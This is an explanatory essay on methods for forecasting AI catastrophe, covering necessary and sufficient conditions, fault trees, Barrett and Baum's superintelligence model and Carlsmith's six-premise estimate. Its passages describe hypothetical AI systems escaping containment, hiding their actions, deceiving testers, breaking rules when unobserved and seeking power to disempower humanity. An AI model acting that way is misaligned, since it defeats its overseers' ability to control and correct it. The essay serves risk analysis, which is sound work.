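# Forecasting how AI could fail catastrophically: necessary conditions, sequences of events and scenarios

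## Why AI catastrophe is forecast through conditions and sequences

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of whether, how and by when AI could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation. The catastrophe, or outcome, is the end state that the forecaster names in advance, with a threshold of harm and a date, such as the death of every human being by 2100. A pathway, or route, is one way events and conditions could lead from the present to that outcome. Philosophers, computer scientists, safety engineers and professional forecasters all make these estimates, and regulators have begun to ask for them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts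 have not agreed on what they are.

AI catastrophe is hard to forecast mainly because it has never happened. An insurer can estimate the risk of kitchen fires from records of past fires, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no cases to count. The forecaster also cannot stage one as an experiment, and a real one might leave nobody to run a second trial. The astronomer Carl Sagan faced the same obstacle, writing in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* (1983) that the long-term consequences of nuclear war do not lend themselves to experimental verification, "at least not more than once".

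A controlled experiment compares two groups that are alike in every respect likely to matter, except for one factor that the experimenter changes in one of them. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the factor made the difference, and enough repetitions show how often it does so. Researchers can't study a global catastrophe this way because there is only one planet with one history, so they have no comparison group and no repetitions. They can, however, test single steps in a pathway to catastrophe. For example, they can give a model the same task a thousand times, add a note to half of the trials saying that nobody is watching, and compare how often the model breaks a rule with and without the note. The results are evidence about one model in one setting. They don't show whether such rule-breaking could spread through a power grid, whether the operators would notice in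 time, or whether the survivors could rebuild.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe such a route as a sequence: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, preservation or recovery fails, and the result is extinction or some other permanent loss. They argue that each step from one stage to the next needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Research on badly specified objectives, or on how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, can establish that a failure mode exists but not how probable extinction is.

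Engineers have dealt with a milder form of this problem for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities through a logical structure. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the study but doubt that its method can be applied to AI unchanged, because it assumes that analysts can identify beforehand how a system might fail. Analysts often cannot do this for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. Forecasters of AI catastrophe still break the outcome into smaller events, but they usually lack the failure records that supported the engineers' probabilities.

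### Conditions: a house fire

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Several conditions are jointly sufficient if together they guarantee the outcome but none of them does alone. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives air as an example of a necessary condition of human life. Air is not sufficient, and neither are air, water and food together, since a person with all three can still die of a fever. Likewise, the necessary conditions listed in a forecast of catastrophe could all be met without the catastrophe following, unless they are also jointly sufficient.

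Most of what people ordinarily call a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. In the standard example, from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), experts blame a house fire on an electrical short circuit. They mean that the short circuit completed a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have started it alone. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if an efficient sprinkler had been in the right spot. Mackie calls such a cause an "INUS condition", an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. He adopted the term, formed from the initials of those four words, at the suggestion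 of D. G. Stove.

His formula makes the structure plain. Let A stand for the short circuit, B for inflammable material and C for a suitably placed sprinkler. Then the fire occurs if and only if

(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or …

Each bracket is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning that it guarantees the fire and contains nothing redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives examples of other brackets, one containing an arsonist, petrol and oxygen, and another containing a burning tree that falls on the house. The absence of a sprinkler counts as a condition just as the presence of a spark does, so the analysis can include missing safeguards.

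Oxygen belongs to the set of conditions for a fire started by a short circuit and to the set for one started by arson, and no house burns without it. Mackie notes that a condition found in every set is necessary for the outcome itself and not only for one way of reaching it. Rewiring the house would prevent only fires started by short circuits, while removing the oxygen would prevent them all. Forecasters could easily confuse these two kinds of condition when they consider autonomy, the capacity of an AI system to act without step-by-step direction. Autonomy seems necessary for a catastrophe in which a system escapes its operators, but it isn't necessary for AI-related catastrophe in general, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

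Mackie also observed that a question about causes assumes a background, which he called the causal field. Someone who asks what causes influenza may want to know why some people catch it and others do not, or may take exposure to the virus as given and want to know why only some of those exposed fall ill. Forecasters also choose a causal field, often without saying so, and two of them can therefore publish different probabilities without disagreeing. Suppose both think that very capable AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance if it arrives and no chance otherwise. The one who takes its arrival as given publishes 10 per cent, while the one who counts it as a condition for catastrophe publishes 5 per cent.

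Mackie's analysis works less well for forecasting. His experts could trace the actual course of the fire and satisfy themselves that no other sufficient set of conditions was present, but a forecaster has no past event to examine and cannot be sure of having listed every sufficient set. Mackie also assumed that some necessary and sufficient condition exists. Forecasters can seldom name a set of conditions that guarantees a catastrophe, so they assign probabilities instead.

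Mackie acknowledged a further difficulty with the INUS analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. At five o'clock, factory hooters sound in Manchester and workers in London go home. The analysis counts the Manchester hooters as a cause of the Londoners' leaving, but silencing them would keep nobody at work in London, because both events depend on the time of day. Some warning signs of an AI catastrophe may likewise help to predict it even though suppressing them would do nothing to prevent it.

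### Sequences and pressures

Mackie's brackets don't specify the order of the conditions inside them, but order can decide whether there is a fire. If a tenant stacks old newspapers against a wall in March and the wiring behind it shorts in April, the house burns. If the wiring shorts first, it scorches some plaster and the tenant calls an electrician, so the wiring is sound by the time the newspapers arrive and the house doesn't burn.

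This is a contingent sequence, a series of events in which each step could have gone otherwise and changes what can follow. The April short circuit did not have to happen, and in the second version it made the electrician's visit possible. A forecast that consists only of conditions leaves out how one event changes what can happen next. For AI, the equivalent question might be whether a minor accident happens before or after operators hand essential services to the system that failed. An early accident may serve as a warning, but once the services depend on the system, operators may have no easy way to switch it off.

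The landlord might postpone repairs because he plans to sell the house next year and does not want to pay for wiring that a buyer will rip out. This motive is a pressure, a standing influence that makes a dangerous condition or decision more likely without being an event in the sequence. He might still call the electrician despite it, or forget the repairs without it. A pressure can also make several dangerous conditions more likely at once, since a landlord who is saving money on wiring is probably saving it on sprinklers too. Competition between AI developers could work in the same way. It harms nobody directly, but it gives each company a reason to shorten its tests, release a system early and put off work on safeguards.

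### Foreseeing the end without the route

Whether a catastrophe will happen and how it would happen are separate questions that matter for different decisions. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention mainly needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, while an engineer deciding where to put a safeguard needs to know which sequences of events could lead to one.

Some writers hold that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead to the same outcome. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story in which an AI exterminates humanity. According to the book's online *Resources for Part II*, the story is not a prediction, because each choice in it may seem plausible, but after a handful of choices that exact path becomes very unlikely. The outcome can still be likely. For example, if a hundred mutually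 exclusive paths lead to it and each has a probability of half a per cent, the outcome has a probability of 50 per cent.

An outcome can be predictable even when its exact timing or the steps leading to it are not. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives a full hour is one in 2<sup>60</sup>, less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a chess spectator who could not guess a strong program's next move can be sure that the program will beat a beginner.

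But in both examples, confidence about the outcome rests on evidence. Physicists have measured decay rates, and chess programs have played enormous numbers of games. No such record exists for AI, so anyone who claims that different routes lead to the same outcome needs to explain why. A good theory of an outcome also tends to imply some predictions about what happens before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month.

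Researchers in this field have long asked for mechanisms. Sagan thought that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake, although he granted that it is natural to suppose some ten thousand nuclear explosions might have catastrophic consequences "even without considering detailed mechanisms". Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar standard to AI. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some could adapt after a very severe disaster.

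A weaker version of the endpoint view survives this objection. Its defenders don't need to know which route history will take, and showing that one route is improbable doesn't refute them. But they do need at least one route in which every step is credible. Describing many routes doesn't help if they all depend on the same implausible step.

### Two families of method

Forecasters who use historical methods may reconstruct how particular disasters happened, or collect past cases similar to the one in question and use the share that ended in disaster as a starting estimate. Those who use scenario-based methods write connected descriptions of how future events could unfold. One example is *AI 2027*, a narrative published in 2025 that gives dates for its events. Forecasters do not have to assign a scenario a probability.

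Forecasts based on frequencies rest on past events, but someone has to decide which past cases resemble advanced AI, and that decision can determine the answer before any counting starts. Scenarios can describe something without precedent, but every added detail makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true as told. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining scenario building, by which they mean mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm, with estimates of each pathway's likelihood and severity. They say most work on catastrophic AI risk stops at the mapping. Scenarios have grown more sophisticated, but there are still few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

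### Two rules of probability

Calculating the probability of a pathway requires one rule for steps that must all happen and another for alternatives. The notation P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A is true.

Along a chain, the forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a house has a 10 per cent chance of a short circuit this year. If one occurs, there is a 50 per cent chance that flammable material is beside it, and if both conditions hold, there is an 80 per cent chance that no working sprinkler covers the spot. If those three conditions suffice for a fire, its probability by this route is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4 per cent. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier conditions hold, because landlords who neglect wiring also tend to neglect sprinklers. If only 40 per cent of all houses in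 the town lack a sprinkler, using that figure instead of 80 per cent would give 2 per cent, half the right answer. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 argument about power-seeking AI is the best-known application of this method to AI catastrophe.

For alternatives, the forecaster adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap:

P(R or S) = P(R) + P(S) − P(R and S)

Let R be the short-circuit route, at 4 per cent, and S an arson route, at 1 per cent. If the two are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the overlap is 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.04 per cent, and the total is 4.96 per cent. Subtracting the overlap makes little difference here, but it is essential when the probabilities are large. Without it, routes at 60 and 50 per cent would add up to an impossible 110 per cent. The true total is 80 per cent if they are independent, and 60 per cent if the less likely route occurs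 only when the other does. For any number of independent routes, the total is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each one fails to occur.

Large overlaps come from shared causes, as another of Mackie's examples shows. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match. Suppose that the injury had a 5 per cent chance of happening, that it was bound to cause both misfortunes, and that nothing else would have caused either. Adding the probabilities of the two routes to defeat would give 10 per cent, but the chance of losing by at least one of them is 5 per cent.

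Leaving out routes to a catastrophe produces the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. The essay *Technology Forecasting* makes a similar point about inventions, which need only one approach to work. A critic of the Wright brothers could have shown correctly that their machine would never fly like a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly. Likewise, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one chain gives the probability of that route, which equals the probability of the catastrophe only if there is no other route.

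## Defining the catastrophe and finding its necessary conditions

A forecaster should define the catastrophe's threshold and date precisely enough that two people looking back would agree on whether it happened.

### Thresholds and dates

Definitions of an AI catastrophe use thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. One of the lowest is in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, gives the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of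 its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, a thousand deaths in a thousand separate incidents would not qualify, even though 51 serious injuries in one incident could. The number of people is a legislative choice, and an earlier draft described in a California Assembly committee analysis set it at more than 100.

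Some forecasters define catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people. Sienicki and Sienicki use three endpoints instead. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible collapse means that civilisation has permanently lost the capacity it needs for a viable future, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

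Researchers disagree about whether losing control is a catastrophe in itself. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assume for their model that it is not, but acknowledge that others may reasonably object. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices as a catastrophe, but not one in which AI systems hold political power and leave people considerable personal freedom. Sienicki and Sienicki would class such a government as an existential outcome if it were permanent and nobody could realistically replace it.

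A forecast's end date matters as much as its threshold for catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, whereas many forecasts stop at 2100. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7 per cent by 2100 and about 95 per cent over three thousand years. Permanent outcomes are also hard to judge by a fixed date because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society that has not recovered by then could still recover later. A forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2100 therefore needs a rule for deciding, in 2100, whether the loss is permanent.

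Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe at one threshold may not be evidence that it could cause one at the next. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, described a project in which he and two colleagues asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could do so with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and scattered to target directly and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Such a pathogen would far exceed the one-tenth threshold without causing extinction.

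The arithmetic makes the gap explicit. Everyone's death includes the death of a tenth, so

P(extinction) = P(a tenth die) × P(extinction | a tenth die)

If the first factor is 4 per cent and the second is 1 per cent, the probability of extinction is 0.04 per cent. Suppose new evidence doubles the first factor to 8 per cent, but only because it raises the probability of a kind of war that humanity would certainly survive. The second factor then falls to 0.5 per cent, and the probability of extinction remains 0.04 per cent.

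Disempowerment can't be measured by deaths, because it could happen gradually and peacefully. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add the probability of an existential outcome that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of one that doesn't. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 4 per cent probability and would lead to an existential outcome one time in ten, while gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 1 per cent probability. The total probability of an existential outcome is then 1.4 per cent, and a forecaster who considered only sudden disasters would miss more than two thirds of it.

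One endpoint can also lead to another. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a LessWrong reply to the RAND project, argues that loss of control would make extinction much easier. An AI that ruled over people could order some of them to make weapons to use against the rest, and it would have no need to hurry. This is a reason to think extinction is more likely after disempowerment than after a nuclear war, but an argument for extinction by this route would also have to explain why the AI would want everyone dead.

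### Working backwards and forwards

Once the forecaster has defined the outcome, they can look for its conditions by working backwards from it or forwards towards it. Jackson and colleagues describe an engineering method for each direction. Fault tree analysis starts from an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. Event tree analysis starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching according to whether each safety system and operator action succeeds or fails.

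Working backwards from a named outcome keeps the analyst to the conditions that matter for it. Working forwards from an AI system can also reveal outcomes that nobody had considered. For example, an analyst might suppose that an AI system that writes software for many companies repeats the same flaw everywhere, then ask whether testers would notice, whether the companies could withdraw the code, and which services would stop if they couldn't. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that combines the two directions, tracing paths from an AI system's characteristics to harms in society and back.

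### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum's model is a fault tree whose top event is a major global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Gates connect each event to the events below it. An AND gate requires all the lower events to produce the upper one, while an OR gate requires only one of them.

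Directly below the catastrophe, an AND gate joins two events. First, a "seed AI", a system able to make successively more intelligent versions of itself, takes off and becomes a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Second, the superintelligence acts unsafely and uses its advantage to cause a catastrophe. Each event requires three conditions, which gives six in the third layer:

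1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The layers below show how each condition could come about. People could build a seed AI by creating a new design, emulating a whole human brain or using some other method, so an OR gate connects these options. Emulation has its own AND gate because engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital representation and then run the simulation.

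The passage on containment shows how easily an analyst can confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI taking off *and* later escaping containment. The second version fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, since containment then fails only if every measure fails. Each of the two failures has an OR gate below it. Takeoff limits can fail in a rapid takeoff that leaves no time for intervention or in a slow one, and the later containment can fail because the developers never used any or because the AI escapes it.

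For the fourth condition, Barrett and Baum mark the gates "AND/OR?" in one version of the tree, because nobody knows what it takes to make an AI's goals safe. Developers might build in safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, or something else. If any one of these four measures is enough for safety, the goals become unsafe only when all four fail, and the gate is an AND. If safety needs all four, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the gate is an OR. The choice of gate can matter more than any estimate of how well a measure works. If each measure had an independent, even chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals would be about 6 per cent with an AND gate and about 94 per cent with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that analysts could calculate the tree with each combination of gates and assign a probability to each combination.

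A fault tree also lets an analyst list its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of bottom-level events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were missing. It is the engineer's counterpart of Mackie's minimal sufficient condition. Barrett and Baum's full tree has a great many minimal cut sets, but a simplified version has only four. In the simplified version, people can build a seed AI only by new design or by emulation, takeoff limits are a single event, and conditions 1, 4, 5 and 6 have no layers beneath them.

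| Cut set | How people build the seed AI | Why later containment fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New design | Developers use none |
| 2 | New design | The AI escapes |
| 3 | Brain scan, translation and simulation | Developers use none |
| 4 | Brain scan, translation and simulation | The AI escapes |

All the sets also share five events: takeoff is possible, takeoff limits fail, human attempts at safe goals fail, the AI does not correct its own goals, and nothing deters it. Within this model, preventing any one of these five would prevent the catastrophe. Perfecting developers' containment would eliminate only the second and fourth sets, and stopping brain emulation would eliminate only the third and fourth.

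The sixth condition may be redundant. Barrett and Baum report Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the condition is met whenever the AI has gained that advantage, so no minimal cut set includes it.

The tree does not include timing, although Barrett and Baum discuss its effects. An early seed AI might run on slower hardware and take off more gradually, which would make it easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Timing therefore affects the third and fourth conditions in opposite directions, which an analyst would miss by treating them as unrelated.

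### Conditions that come in degrees

Sienicki and Sienicki also examine catastrophes in which an AI acts on its own, but they do not assume superintelligence or a takeoff. They describe the system and its surroundings under six headings. Capability means the abilities relevant to the task, and a narrow ability can be enough if the system works through a powerful interface. Autonomy is how far the system chooses and carries out actions without approval at every stage. Access is its channel of influence, such as a software tool or just a person who follows its advice. Persistence is how long its activity continues, for example through stored memory or scheduled tasks. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how people and other systems will respond and to change plans accordingly. Weak safeguards are failings in evaluation, monitoring, containment, intervention and governance.

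They summarise the route with the expression

ρ = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

in which the first five letters stand for capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, M for the divergence of the system's behaviour from what its designers intended, and W for the weakness of safeguards. They leave the function f unspecified. The expression identifies what an analyst should investigate but does not produce a probability, and it doesn't assume that every factor must be high.

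Sienicki and Sienicki warn that their list is "neither a universal checklist" nor a set of sufficient conditions. Misuse doesn't require much autonomy, and even an AI acting autonomously might not need to persist for long, because a single brief action could have lasting consequences.

These factors come in degrees, whereas an event in Barrett and Baum's tree either happens or doesn't. To use autonomy as a condition, a forecaster must first state a level and a date, such as "by 2030 a system can run a company's payments for a month without human approval". The forecaster can then ask whether the catastrophe depends on that statement being true.

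### Removing a condition

ERIM's *Reduction of complexity*, a page from a management research institute in Rotterdam, describes a necessary condition as one whose absence other factors can't compensate for. A forecaster can test for this by supposing that the condition is false, letting everything else adjust, and looking for a credible way the outcome could still happen by the stated date. If there is one, the condition isn't necessary. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the condition is necessary, because the forecaster may not have thought of it.

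Lawyers ask a similar question when they apply the "but-for" test. OpenWA Pressbooks' *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a fire that would not have happened without oxygen. However, when the test is applied to a single past event, it can identify causes that are not necessary for events of that kind, such as the short circuit in Mackie's house fire.

Barrett and Baum's first condition, that AI takeoff to superintelligence is possible, is necessary for the route in their tree, which is all they claim, but not for AI catastrophe in general. Cappelen and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if no AI could ever take off. In their scenario, millions of AI systems with roughly human-level intelligence control large parts of the economy and many weapons, and strategic competition between them and humanity ends in destruction.

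Vermeer gives a shorter list of conditions for extinction in Scientific American. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going without human support. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The list best fits the case they studied, an AI that sets out to kill everyone. But people who wanted extinction could use an AI that didn't have that objective itself. An AI might also destroy humanity in pursuit of something else, as in the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a chess-playing system that hoards the world's resources to improve its game. Vermeer maintains that none of the scenarios his team examined could happen by accident, so whether the first condition is necessary remains in dispute. Persuasion may not be necessary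 either, since an AI that already governed people might be able to command them.

Whether a condition is necessary can depend on the threshold for catastrophe. Vermeer counts an AI's ability to keep operating without people as a necessary condition for extinction, because some people would survive the initial collapse of society and only further action could kill them. The condition isn't necessary if the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, because an AI could kill that many people and stop working the next day.

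Some items on a list are only alternative ways of meeting a condition. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examines the argument that AI systems with the wrong goals will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. She considers two ways a system could acquire such goals. In specification gaming, it learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal is not what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming and much more speculative evidence of goal misgeneralisation. If researchers eliminated either problem, the other could still produce misaligned goals, so neither is necessary even for this route to catastrophe. Misalignment is necessary for this route but not for catastrophe in general, because people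 could deliberately misuse a system that was perfectly aligned with them.

### Trivial conditions

Some conditions pass the removal test but are almost useless for forecasting. AI could not cause a catastrophe without electricity, for example, but nearly every future worth considering will have it, including nearly all of those that turn out well.

Political scientists have proposed many necessary conditions for events such as revolutions and have had to sort the informative ones from the rest. In *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, Goertz (2006) asks whether a condition is trivial, how relevant it is, and whether it is more important than another necessary condition. He develops measures for each and applies them to Theda Skocpol's comparison of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, among other cases.

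One of his tools is the two-by-two table, which sorts cases by whether the condition was present and whether the outcome occurred. A forecaster has no past cases to sort but can use imagined ones. For example, a forecaster might imagine a hundred equally likely futures, five of which contain a catastrophe.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity is available | 5 | 95 |
| Electricity is not available | 0 | 0 |
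| Operators cannot shut the system down | 5 | 15 |
| Operators can shut it down | 0 | 80 |

Both conditions are necessary in this example, since no catastrophe occurs unless both hold. Learning that electricity is available leaves the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Learning that the operators cannot shut the system down raises it to 25 per cent, and learning that they can reduces it to zero.

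A condition may also be trivial because of how the forecaster defines it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI destroys humanity only if AI systems become "extremely powerful", which they define as having the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. This definition rules out any counterexample. Barrett and Baum's condition that a takeoff is possible is a more specific claim about the world, so it can turn out to be unnecessary. Broadening a condition often makes it more likely to be necessary but less likely to be informative.

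Small changes in wording can make a trivial condition demanding. "Electricity exists" excludes almost nothing, but Vermeer's fourth condition would require, among other things, that power stations keep running after their human operators are dead. That would take automated maintenance, fuel supplies and spare parts, and a forecaster could look for evidence of progress on each.

### Ceilings and floors

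Let K mean that every condition on a list holds. Any catastrophe happens either with K or without it, so

P(catastrophe) = P(K) × P(catastrophe | K) + P(not K) × P(catastrophe | not K)

If every condition on the list is truly necessary, a catastrophe cannot happen when one of them is missing. The second product is then zero, leaving

P(catastrophe) = P(K) × P(catastrophe | K)

No probability exceeds 1, so the catastrophe can be no more probable than K. The probability that all the conditions hold is a ceiling.

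Suppose a forecaster has identified three necessary conditions for a catastrophe. The first has a probability of 60 per cent, the second 50 per cent if the first holds, and the third 40 per cent if the first two hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 12 per cent chance that all three hold, which is the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe follows in a quarter of those cases, its probability is 3 per cent. Publishing 12 per cent as the probability of catastrophe would overstate it fourfold.

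The catastrophe also cannot be more likely than any one of its necessary conditions. If one condition has a 20 per cent chance of holding, the catastrophe has at most a 20 per cent chance of happening, whatever the probabilities of the others. A forecaster can use this limit without estimating how the conditions depend on one another.

A list that describes one sufficient route to the catastrophe gives a minimum probability rather than a maximum, because the catastrophe might also happen in other ways. Joe Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI describe a route of this kind. If a sufficient route has three steps with conditional probabilities of 50, 20 and 20 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is at least 2 per cent. Together with the necessary conditions above, this would put the probability between 2 and 12 per cent. The estimate of 3 per cent fits if other routes contribute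 the remaining 1 percentage point.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the claim that the conditions are necessary. Suppose the forecaster has overlooked some routes to catastrophe, and there is a 5 per cent chance of one even when at least one of the three conditions is missing. Futures in which all three conditions hold still contribute 3 per cent, but the other futures now contribute 0.88 × 0.05, or 4.4 per cent. The total is 7.4 per cent, and more than half of it comes from futures the forecaster had treated as safe.

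Conditions that are necessary for only one route to catastrophe limit the probability of that route alone. If the three conditions apply to an AI takeover, then a takeover could contribute at most 12 per cent, and deliberate misuse could raise the overall probability well above that. Barrett and Baum's six conditions likewise cannot set an upper limit on the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole. They cannot set a lower limit either, unless all six together guarantee the outcome.

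The number of conditions on the list should not affect the final probability. Suppose the forecaster thinks of a fourth necessary condition, with a 50 per cent chance of holding if the first three do. The ceiling falls from 12 to 6 per cent. Because the new condition is necessary, all the catastrophes fall in the half of cases where it holds, so the probability of catastrophe when every condition holds must rise from 25 to 50 per cent, and the product remains 3 per cent. A forecaster who adds the fourth condition but leaves that probability at 25 per cent will wrongly halve the final estimate to 1.5 per cent.

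## Estimating a chain of conditions

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that there was about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He reached this figure by multiplying the conditional probabilities of his six premises. Other people have since used much the same chain to get estimates of 1 per cent and 77 per cent. They disagree partly about AI and partly about whether multiplying probabilities in this way gives sensible answers.

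### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and strategic awareness means that this model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain by having power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so he expects an APS system with the wrong objectives would often have a reason to acquire power and to resist people who tried to take it back.

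His premises, each with its probability given the ones before it, are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40 per cent).
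4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95 per cent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1 per cent.

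Carlsmith bases the figure for feasibility on his own view of how fast AI is progressing, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He thinks strong incentives are likely because planning and an accurate picture of the world should help with many of the tasks people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those tasks instead.

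Carlsmith gives the premise about difficulty only 40 per cent because developers can get by with a system that does not seek power in the situations it will actually meet, with whatever limits and monitoring surround it. He does expect it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances. Ordinary testing should also expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceive the testers, and he is unsure how common that would be.

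If dangerous but tempting systems are much easier to build than safe ones, somebody will probably deploy them, so Carlsmith puts the probability of serious harm, meaning more than a trillion dollars of damage, at 65 per cent. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke some response, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but damage on that scale is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone, so he gives that next step a probability of 40 per cent.

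### What the 5 per cent covers

The product is the probability that all six premises are true by 2070. It leaves out people who use AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. It also leaves out some catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, such as those that could follow if a developer released a dangerous system by accident, or built one out of curiosity when there was little incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he studies and would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases. A later end date would raise it further.

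In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, but small increases would be enough. Raising each of the first five by 15 per cent of its value, to roughly 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, doubles the product to just over 10 per cent. Few people could justify choosing 46 per cent over 40 on a question like this. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he found that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

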